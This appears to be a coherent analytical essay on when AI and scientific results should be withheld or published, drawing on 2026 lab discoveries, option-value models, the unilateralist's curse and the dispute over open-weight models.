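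Chance deserves more credit than it usually gets. On 6 October OpenAI had released manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Suppose a second company tries the same 4,000 and also solves 372, with no contact and no tendency for both to solve the easier ones. Each problem then has a 9.3 per cent chance of being on the second company's list, so the lists would share

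372 × 0.093 ≈ 35 problems.

If both companies' solutions are spread evenly over three months, their solutions to a shared problem have a 1 − (80/90)², or 21 per cent, chance of falling within ten days of each other. Chance alone would then produce about seven near-simultaneous discoveries. The second company's figures are invented, and the true overlap would be larger because some problems are easier than others. A handful of such pairs is therefore not evidence of leaks.

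### What the coincidences leave out

The sample of 2026 discoveries is probably biased toward problems that two companies solved at about the same time, because problems with only one solver so far get less attention. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November, and Aaronson's account a few days later mentioned no matching proof from OpenAI. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release may also have had only one solver.

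Release dates are closer together than discovery dates. A company that learns of a rival's proof has a strong reason to publish its own at once and claim a share of the credit, even if its proof is months old. In the 3-SAT case, Anthropic gave its discovery date, but OpenAI's is not public. OpenAI found its proof at most ten days after Anthropic if it was second, but the gap could be longer if it was first.

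Most failures are not made public. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 90 successes among the 500 problems that AI models ranked as the most important. If companies don't disclose problems that one model solved and two others failed to solve, the public record will exaggerate how often discoveries are made twice.

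Solutions to famous problems are also unusually easy to rediscover, because everyone knows the question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had been in the literature for 27 years, and a model can check its attempts with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Researchers looking for a better way to train AI models have no such specific question to start from, and testing a method may take a large and expensive run. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods look modest at small scale. A withheld training method could therefore stay secret for much longer than a withheld proof. But companies are all trying to improve the same scores with similar equipment, and the o1 case suggests that a method with visible benefits does not stay exclusive for long.

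### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a much more dangerous pair of discoveries, made while testing unreleased models. Each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

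Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries were a week or half a year apart. The claim that they were made separately also rests on the companies' own account. The 3-SAT episode makes that claim easy to believe, but the two cases may share a cause, since both companies deliberately test what their models can do against codes.

The announcement itself reveals that such weaknesses exist, that a current model can find them, and that they lie in the older mathematics and not in the newer standards. This is the sort of attention hazard Bostrom described. But the companies could hardly have asked the whole world to change its encryption without giving a reason, and the government had already urged a faster change three days earlier.

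Here the secret has to last only until people have moved to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, so they need it to last up to about seven months. Banks, hospitals and governments with old equipment will need longer. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a method is available, and changing standards later does not protect those recordings.

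How long the methods stay secret probably depends on when others have a model good enough to find them. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If a cryptographic weakness costs about as little to find, an outsider would need little more than an equally capable model and the right question. A fair first guess for open-weight models would then be Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for cyberattack skills, plus however long the companies' internal models had been ahead of their public ones. Other closed developers might find the methods much sooner.

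Models fail at most hard problems, so a second success might need many attempts or some luck, and few people outside the large companies could afford thousands of agents. Both would lengthen the delay, but the announcement will also make many more people look for the result, which would shorten it. On balance, the delay seems long enough to help only organisations that act quickly.

The two companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. These safeguards work on hosted models, for the same reasons that recall does, but they don't restrict an open-weight model with the same ability.

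The companies did not treat all such findings alike. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without exposing anyone. One would expect a company concerned about safety to withhold only the results that threaten working systems.

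### Safety or advantage?

The motive for withholding most results is much less clear. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected this to change as models became more powerful.

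In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One of them said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. An employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Google's Gemini model in a poor light beside GPT-4, a decision unrelated to keeping dangerous knowledge secret. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws.

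The six-month embargo is longer than the average lag of open models on Epoch AI's index. Some competitors looking for a valuable idea may find it before the embargo ends. The embargo still makes commercial sense, because a few months' lead on a new product is worth a lot of money. To protect against misuse, it would need to delay publication until some event, such as a defence being ready, and the newspaper's report did not mention one.

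How a company treats its product often reveals more than its reasons for withholding the paper. OpenAI kept o1's method and raw reasoning secret but sold access to the model from the first day. It was evidently more worried about competitors building a reasoning model than about people using one. With GPT-2, it had withheld the product itself, at a time when it had nothing to sell. With the cryptographic weaknesses, both companies informed the government, which has to organise the defence, and gained no obvious product from keeping quiet. They did gain some good publicity, and neither wants its model to be responsible for breaking the internet's security.

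Sometimes the two motives lead to the same decision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

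A company would give that reason whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to win it, and outsiders can't tell which from the redactions. However, METR saw the redacted evidence and could publish its conclusion, so readers have an independent estimate even though they can't check how METR arrived at it.

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October mathematics release contained hundreds of proofs but gave the prompts for only ten, along with a condensed summary of the model's attempts at those ten problems. Anyone can study and reuse the theorems, but OpenAI kept private the model that found them and most of what its operators know about how to direct it.

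## When is it worth delaying a publication that cannot be undone?

An author who withholds a result gains some time, often only a few months, before somebody else publishes it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on what the author can learn in that time. Economists worked out the basic argument in the 1970s while studying what to do with forests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

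A government that preserves a forest can still clear it for farmland later, but once it does, it cannot get the same forest back. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth and much less about what is in the forest. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild relative of corn found in a remote part of Mexico where development was planned. The wild plant is perennial, while farmers have to replant corn every year, so a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year. If developers had reached the area before botanists did, the plant would have been lost without anyone knowing its value.

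Analysts usually estimated the average benefit of each choice and recommended the choice with the larger average. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this method leads to the irreversible choice too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Analysts who compare averages treat the decision as if nobody will learn anything later, but a government that waits can see new evidence before choosing.

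OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with invented figures for a government deciding whether to clear a forest. If the government waits one period and then keeps the forest, the total benefit is 320 if the forest contains something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If it waits and then clears the forest, the benefit is 140 in both cases. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If the government commits now to permanent preservation, it can expect (320 + 60) / 2 = 190. If it waits, it can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, so it can expect (320 + 140) / 2 = 230. Clearing the forest today is therefore the best choice only if it yields more than 230, not just more than 190.

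The difference of 40 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it, in effect, as

option value = E[max(clear, keep)] − max(E[clear], E[keep])

where E is the average over the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. It can't be negative, because choosing after seeing the evidence is on average at least as good as choosing before. It also doesn't depend on a fear of risk, so even a government that cares only about averages should count it. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had left it out.

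However, the OECD points out that delay has no option value if no new information will resolve the uncertainty. Option value can also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, it mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what forests are worth.

### A model of the decision to publish

The same reasoning applies to an author deciding whether to publish a result. The table lists what the author needs to estimate, with invented values in arbitrary units.

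| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of publishing now | 10 |
| H | Harm if the result proves critical | 300 |
| p | Probability that it proves critical | 0.02 |
| D | Benefit lost by publishing late | 1 |
| q | Probability that waiting reveals whether it is critical | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| r | Probability that someone else publishes it meanwhile | 0 to 0.8 |

Publishing now is worth B − pH on average, which is 10 − 6 = 4, so a plain comparison of expected benefit and harm favours publication.

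Suppose instead that the author waits and nobody else publishes. With probability qp, the author learns that the result is critical and never publishes it, which is worth 0. With probability q(1 − p), the author learns that it is harmless and publishes it late, which is worth B − D. With probability 1 − q, the author learns nothing and publishes late anyway, which is worth B − D − pH on average. Waiting is then worth

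q(1 − p)(B − D) + (1 − q)(B − D − pH).

Subtracting the value of publishing now, B − pH, leaves

qp(H − B + D) − D.

Delay reduces the benefit of publication from B to B − D. With probability qp, the author discovers the danger in time and avoids the harm H, but gives up the late benefit B − D.

If someone else publishes during the delay, the result is public anyway and the author's waiting has made no difference. This happens with probability r, so the full formula is

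gain from waiting = (1 − r)[qp(H − B + D) − D].

With q = 0.5 and r = 0, the gain from waiting is 0.01 × 291 − 1 = 1.91. Waiting is therefore worth 5.91, compared with 4 for publishing now.

| Gain from waiting | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| q = 0.1 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.08 |

Economists have used "option value" for two slightly different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning for someone who is already waiting from the net value of waiting. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. An author who is still deciding whether to delay needs the net value. With q = 0.5 and r = 0, the learning is worth 2.91, but delay reduces the payoff by 1, so the net value of waiting is 1.91.

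The answer also depends on the other inputs. If nobody else is about to publish, waiting is worthwhile only if q is above about 17 per cent. If q is 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile as long as p is above 0.7 per cent and the loss from delay is below about 2.9, or 29 per cent of the benefit. A small suspicion can therefore justify a delay only if little is lost by waiting.

By these thresholds, delaying the papers picked out in the imaginary screening programme would be worthwhile, even though most were false alarms. Only 1 in 1,000 papers in that field was critical, so delaying every paper would lose about 0.85 per paper. Among the papers the reviewers picked out, about 1 in 63 was critical, so delaying all of them would gain about 1.3 per paper. But nobody has shown that real reviewers can raise the proportion of critical papers that much.

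### When a rival is close behind

The factor 1 − r can reduce the gain from delay but can't turn it into a loss. When a rival publishes, the author loses the protection of secrecy, but the public also gets the benefit of the result. So expecting someone else to publish soon is not enough reason to publish today.

It can become a reason if secrecy causes losses that the author can't recover when a rival publishes. The author may have spent money on secure computers and legal advice, or may lose the credit for the discovery. Suppose these losses come to 0.5, whatever the rival does. With q = 0.5, the net gain from waiting is then 1.41 at r = 0 and −0.12 at r = 0.8. The two choices are equally good when r is about 0.74.

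The value of r depends on the length of the delay. If rivals need six months on average and are equally likely to publish in any month, r reaches 0.74 after about eight months, which is only a little longer than the recent lags between hosted and open-weight AI models. A shorter delay makes it less likely that a rival will publish first, but gives the author less time to learn anything, so q falls too. Waiting is much more useful for questions that a few months of testing can settle than for questions about what other people will build in ten years.

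### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that whatever the author learns is correct. But in the botulinum case, researchers kept a gene sequence secret because of a danger that later tests did not confirm. If false alarms are possible, an author who waits will sometimes permanently suppress a harmless result, which makes waiting less valuable.

If the delay teaches the author nothing, publishing is still sensible only if B − D is larger than pH, which with these figures means p must be below 3 per cent. An author who thinks p is higher should keep waiting or never publish.

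Other simplifications make waiting look worse than it is. If the delay gives others time to prepare defences that reduce H by a tenth, waiting gains another 0.3 in the example with q = 0.5 and r = 0. Rivals may also be more willing to publish a harmless result than a dangerous one. If so, the public gets most of the harmless results on time from somebody else, and the author's silence still helps when the result is dangerous.

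The harm from delay can also be irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate policy: spending too early may waste money that nobody can recover, but waiting may allow permanent damage. Similarly, a laboratory that withholds a method for developing drugs can publish it next year, but that will not help patients who die in the meantime. A large D can represent such losses if the author thinks to include them.

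Authors may not bear the losses that the formula counts. In the economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an AI company that keeps its system closed earns money from customers and can still release the system later. Waiting may therefore be profitable even if the company learns nothing about danger. A university researcher usually earns nothing by waiting, and a rival may publish first. One would expect companies to withhold more than is best for everyone and academics to withhold less.

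Publication also shows competitors how far the author has got. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines a theoretical race in which competitors can gain speed by neglecting safety. They compete less fiercely if they learn that they are far apart, but may neglect safety more if they learn that they are close. Openness can therefore reduce or increase the danger, and the formula for a single author omits both effects.

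### Learning about a result that nobody may study

The most doubtful input is q. If only the author knows the result, it isn't obvious how anyone will discover its importance. If q = 0, waiting only loses D.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology whose harms become apparent with time, however few people use it. Some industries that adopt it may be unable to stop using it if it proves harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that even a society that cares only about average outcomes should adopt the technology gradually. They also find that faster progress in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it is misused.

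Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. If only real use reveals the harm, then keeping a technology unused teaches nobody anything. Let µ be the probability of harm before anyone uses it and x the share of the economy that adopts it, and suppose that existing harm comes to light with probability x. If no harm appears, the new probability is

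µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ].

If the probability µ starts at 0.2, a trial in half the economy that shows no sign of harm lowers it to about 0.11. Without a trial, it stays at 0.2.

Gans finds that if people can stop using the technology, this kind of learning favours faster adoption. If they can't, those who initially expect more good than harm should be more cautious than they would be without the chance to learn, while those who expect more harm may still benefit from trying it on a small scale. The author in the example expects more good than harm, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the expected harm of 6. By this reasoning, a limited release may be better than either full publication or complete secrecy.

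A paper is hard to release on a small scale because its first readers can pass it on to everyone else. A hosted AI model is much easier to limit, since its developer can start with a thousand users. But those users may not include the people who would cause harm, so a small release may not reveal the danger.

Researchers can show a paper or method to a few specialists before publishing it. Suppose this raises q from 0.1 to 0.5 but creates a 30 per cent chance of a leak. The gain from waiting, before any fixed costs, rises from −0.42 to 0.7 × 1.91 = 1.34, so consulting the specialists is well worth the risk in this example. But Esvelt complains that scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice, presumably because an adviser might use the idea first.

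Withheld results can also become easier to judge without anyone studying them, because other people's publications may supply missing evidence. Turner's idea about plutonium became more plausible when the neptunium paper appeared a few weeks later. An author who waits for such evidence cannot control when it appears, and rivals can read it too.

### Who gains more from a publication?

H depends on who will read the result and what they can do with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists questions for judging whether a publication will help attackers more than defenders.

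An author should ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers, and whether they could use it. Some attackers would never read the paper, and others would lack the equipment. The author should ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether an effective defence is possible, how many people would work on it after publication, and how much it would cost to deploy everywhere.

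Shevlane and Dafoe's examples come out very differently.

| What someone might publish | Can defenders respond? | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Yes, often within weeks, and updates can install the fix automatically | Defenders, if the software maker hears first |
| A way to derive a building's master key, published in 2003 | Only by changing locks, building by building | Attackers |
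| A design for enriching uranium, in the 1960s | Hardly, since it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter | Attackers |

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing the customs of computer security, where prompt disclosure often helps defenders. But many misuses of AI exploit human habits that nobody can easily change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which is useful nearly all the time. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

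Since 2020, AI models have also become very good at finding flaws in software, and computer security is a better comparison for research on that ability. Defenders can use these models to find and patch flaws, so withholding them slows defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models open-weight release using illustrative figures, in which controlled access has only 18 per cent of the defensive reach of open release.

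Publication makes the biggest difference to people who could use a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the author publishes. A new insight may help a leading laboratory that had almost found it, working code helps less skilled programmers, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training. So showing that a hostile government could have made the discovery itself isn't enough to justify publishing, because many less capable people could not have made it. Lewis and colleagues similarly think that authors can share easily discovered hazards more freely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated than when they are many and unskilled.

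An experiment on mousepox shows how hard these questions can be. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control the mouse population reported that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise create such a virus without realising the danger. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper had helped defenders, because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. But Lewis and colleagues also think the result would give attackers a large part of what they would need. Because the worst case was a global catastrophe, they think the benefit of raising the alarm had to be greater than in the botulinum case to justify publication.

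Shevlane and Dafoe advise authors to consider the whole line of research rather than a single paper. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to remove that limitation. So p in the formula should include harms from the improved versions a paper is likely to lead to, which makes it larger and even harder to estimate.

The framework leaves out every benefit unrelated to security, such as medical progress or economic growth. A paper may help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing for those benefits.

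### Is it an excuse that someone else will publish?

Shevlane and Dafoe say authors may consider whether attackers would discover a result themselves, but not whether another research group would publish it. They want each author to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every group could justify publishing on the grounds that another group would, and all of them would publish something that none of them wanted in print.

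The formula partly supports them. If secrecy has no fixed cost, r never changes the decision and can be left out. With the fixed cost of 0.5, r can change the decision, and it matters who the other publishers are.

Suppose that two groups have the same result and that each thinks r is 0.8, mainly because of the other group. Acting alone, each expects to lose 0.12 by waiting, so both publish. If both waited, the only remaining risk would come from outsiders, which might reduce r to 0.2. The delay would then be worth 0.8 × 1.91, or about 1.53. Subtracting the groups' combined loss of 1 from keeping the result secret leaves a gain of 0.53, so they do better by agreeing to wait. Even without an agreement, waiting is worthwhile for each group if there is more than about a 33 per cent chance that the other will wait too.

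Ignoring r can give the wrong answer, though. If five groups have the result and all keep it secret, their losses from secrecy total 2.5, which is more than the delay is worth. Each group would calculate a gain of 1.41 from waiting if it set r to zero, but the field as a whole would lose. Shevlane and Dafoe's question gives the right answer here if authors count everyone's losses.

The question also doesn't settle what to do about people who will publish regardless of what others decide. A norm among American laboratories can't bind a foreign company that has already announced a release date, and an author who ignores that company gives up the benefits of publishing for secrecy that won't last. When weighing a delay, it seems reasonable to take into account only those publishers who clearly won't follow the same rule.

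In practice, authors have a motive to put too many people in the second category. Pegram, for example, overestimated how far Columbia's results had already spread in 1939. A rule that ignores r will sometimes waste effort on a secret that can't be kept, but it also prevents authors from using a guess about their rivals to justify publication. For a result that could do very great harm, wasting that effort is probably the better mistake to risk.

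### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous result may be published even if every group that holds it wants the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take some action without the others' consent. Each estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but one positive estimate is enough, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic person.

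One example is the European rabbit. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that publishing a result has a true value of V, and that each of N groups makes an independent error in estimating it. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that at least one group publishes is

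P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1, so that publication is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes by mistake if its error is above 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If each group's chance of error stays the same, the chance that at least one publishes is 29 per cent with two groups, about 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

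The groups can reduce the danger by raising their standards for publication. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of such results also follow a bell curve around zero, each of two groups should publish only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. The next table compares two ways for four groups to decide.

| True value of publishing | At least one publishes if each acts on any positive estimate | At least one publishes if each requires an estimate above 1 |
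|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 50% | 9% |
| +0.5 (mildly beneficial) | 99% | 77% |

The higher standard prevents most harmful publications, but it also keeps some beneficial results unpublished. To apply it, a group must roughly estimate how many others have the result, which secrecy makes harder.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest other remedies. The groups can share their evidence, although this may be risky when the evidence is itself the secret. They can vote and accept the majority's decision even if they disagree with it. If they can't communicate, each group can publish only if it thinks a majority would approve. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias towards publication, because height is unrelated to optimism, but few people would accept such a rule.

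In practice, groups' errors are probably not independent. Physicists with the same training may all overlook the same danger, in which case a vote among them will not help. Groups can also learn from what others have done, which *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses. A group that knows three others have had the same result for a year and not published it has some reason to doubt its own optimism. But silence is ambiguous, because other groups may be protecting a product or may not have found the result at all.

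The same arithmetic works against publication when several people each have a veto. Suppose four reviewers with vetoes judge a paper whose true value is +1. If each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, about half of such papers never appear. A company that requires every manager's approval therefore replaces a bias towards publication with a bias towards secrecy, while a majority vote avoids both biases.

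A more fundamental objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against publication. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

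Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures. They also suggest that the voters could include people the decision would affect, which might have changed the result in Ellsberg's case. They concede that where deference to authority already holds people back too much, the unilateralist's curse may bring independent action closer to the best level. They think such excessive deference was more common in earlier centuries than in modern science, which rewards originality and being first.

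The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of action. When a maverick publishes a mistaken theory, other scientists can refute it, and the occasional brilliant success may easily make up for many such failures. Refutation can't help when someone publishes a method for mass harm that works. The case for deferring to others' judgement is therefore much stronger for the few results that might do enormous and permanent damage than for unpopular research in general.

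## What publication policies are proposed, and what does each assume?

An author who decides about one paper at a time often can't tell what other groups with the same result will do. A policy for the whole field would help, and people have proposed several for AI research, from publishing nearly everything to making some publications a crime. Their supporters mostly agree that nobody can recall released weights, but disagree about how much harm the next release would add and whom to trust with anything kept secret.

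### Openness by default

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for releasing model weights. Many kinds of safety research need the weights, because a researcher who can only send questions to a hosted model can't look inside it. Developers also retire hosted models regularly, so other researchers can't repeat earlier experiments. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

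Open weights also spread power, because anyone who has them can change the model's behaviour, whereas the developer of a hosted model decides alone what it may do. If thousands of products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues hope that people who adapt open models to their own needs will produce more variety.

They add several caveats. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data can't trace where its bias came from. Developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. And open weights don't make the chip market less concentrated.

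Released weights appeal to users partly because they can't be withdrawn. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, but a company running downloaded weights would have kept its model. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that episode made it reasonable to worry about government limits on open models.

Kapoor and colleagues want critics to measure marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and older software. An analyst should first identify the attackers and their resources, then describe the existing risk and defences. The analyst should then show what open models add, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties.

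Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't demonstrated an increase in risk, but this doesn't show that the risks are small. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too.

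The second verdict is now out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically. By October 2026 an open-weight model had cheaply turned Firefox patches into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had stated their assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, so their method is still sound. But a model released because its marginal risk was judged to be low can't be recalled if that judgement stops being true.

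The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10 per cent more likely than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely. One answer is to compare every release with the risk at a fixed date or with the same model in hosted form, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines. They also concede that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. The second gap is serious for research whose importance appears only years later.

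### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the American government considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation.

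On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted.

The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose restrictions because, they argue, attackers will have advanced AI in any case and defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argue that closed models can be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. They cite open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it.

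The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Users of an open-source program want fixes for its flaws and install them. If an open model turns out to help with a crime, its developer can publish a safer version, but the criminals have no reason to switch to it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published three days later, he wrote that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would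 take years even in the best case.

Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Sacks means that Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answers that the tests could exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

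Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open ones. So we can't judge from their motives who is right about attackers and defenders. The answer probably differs between software and biology, which is a reason to test models for particular abilities rather than adopt a general rule for or against open weights. But Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading China to take part.

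### Review and staged release

Compulsory testing would apply to finished models, while other proposals would also have someone review papers, code and data. In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, held a dinner with OpenAI to try out such a review. The guests played the review board of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an invented breakthrough with possible malicious uses.

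Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests doubted a review board could prevent publication altogether, since other laboratories might make the same advance and publish it. They thought a board could more realistically delay it by a few months or years, so it should ask what anyone would do with that time. If a handful of companies could install a defence, warning them before publication makes sense. Many guests also thought it easier to change a project at the design stage than to suppress its results afterwards.

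A later survey of 20 researchers found little agreement. One group still preferred openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted circles. The researchers did agree that any restrictions should follow a common standard across organisations.

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, found that OpenAI's example had already influenced others. The developers of a similar model, Grover, withheld a large version partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs published a model with 345 million weights, reasoning that other groups had already released models of that size. Its restraint therefore depended entirely on what the least cautious competitor had released.

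Crootof discusses two ways review could go wrong. A company may exaggerate a danger to protect its commercial secrets, as critics might suspect of Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers. Crootof proposes that the company publish what its system can do and why it is withholding the rest, so that outsiders can judge its reasons. Review could also lead to paralysis, because reviewers who reason that disclosure is permanent and future harm unknowable can justify withholding almost anything. Crootof wants them to count the benefits lost by withholding too, and to agree on principles before a particular case tempts them to favour their own interests.

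Reviewers might also fail to recognise a dangerous result, which is a harder problem. The people who wrote the dinner guests' hypothetical cases anticipated realistic video, automatic detection of software flaws and models that could hold a conversation, all of which now exist. But these were finished systems with obvious misuses. The transformer paper described a better way to translate, and the same guests might well have approved it quickly.

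Staged release reduces the need for foresight, because a developer can watch what people do with a smaller or more limited version. It suits models much better than ideas. OpenAI could release GPT-2 in four sizes, but there is no partial version of the transformer architecture to publish first.

### Secrecy chosen by developers

Some developers have not waited for a common standard. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was announced, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and two other founders about when to stop sharing. He argued that in a hard takeoff, where an AI rapidly improves far beyond human ability, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind (quoted in Willison, 2024).

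Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, it would "make sense to start being less open". He wrote that everybody should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which released the exchange while Musk was suing it.

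Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, made a similar argument in more detail. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of an advanced AI is ready. A developer with a long lead can take those six months and stay ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, a developer that pauses may lose the lead to someone less careful. For the same reason, it can't accept a safeguard that makes its AI much slower. Open models now trail hosted ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so a leading developer may already be unable to pause for six months without losing its lead.

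Bostrom does not conclude that developers should keep everything secret, because sharing different things has different effects.

| What a developer shares | What Bostrom expects |
|---|---|
| Methods and source code | Quick benefits now, but a closer race later, with less room for safety |
| Safety techniques | Clearly good, unless they reveal too much about the rest |
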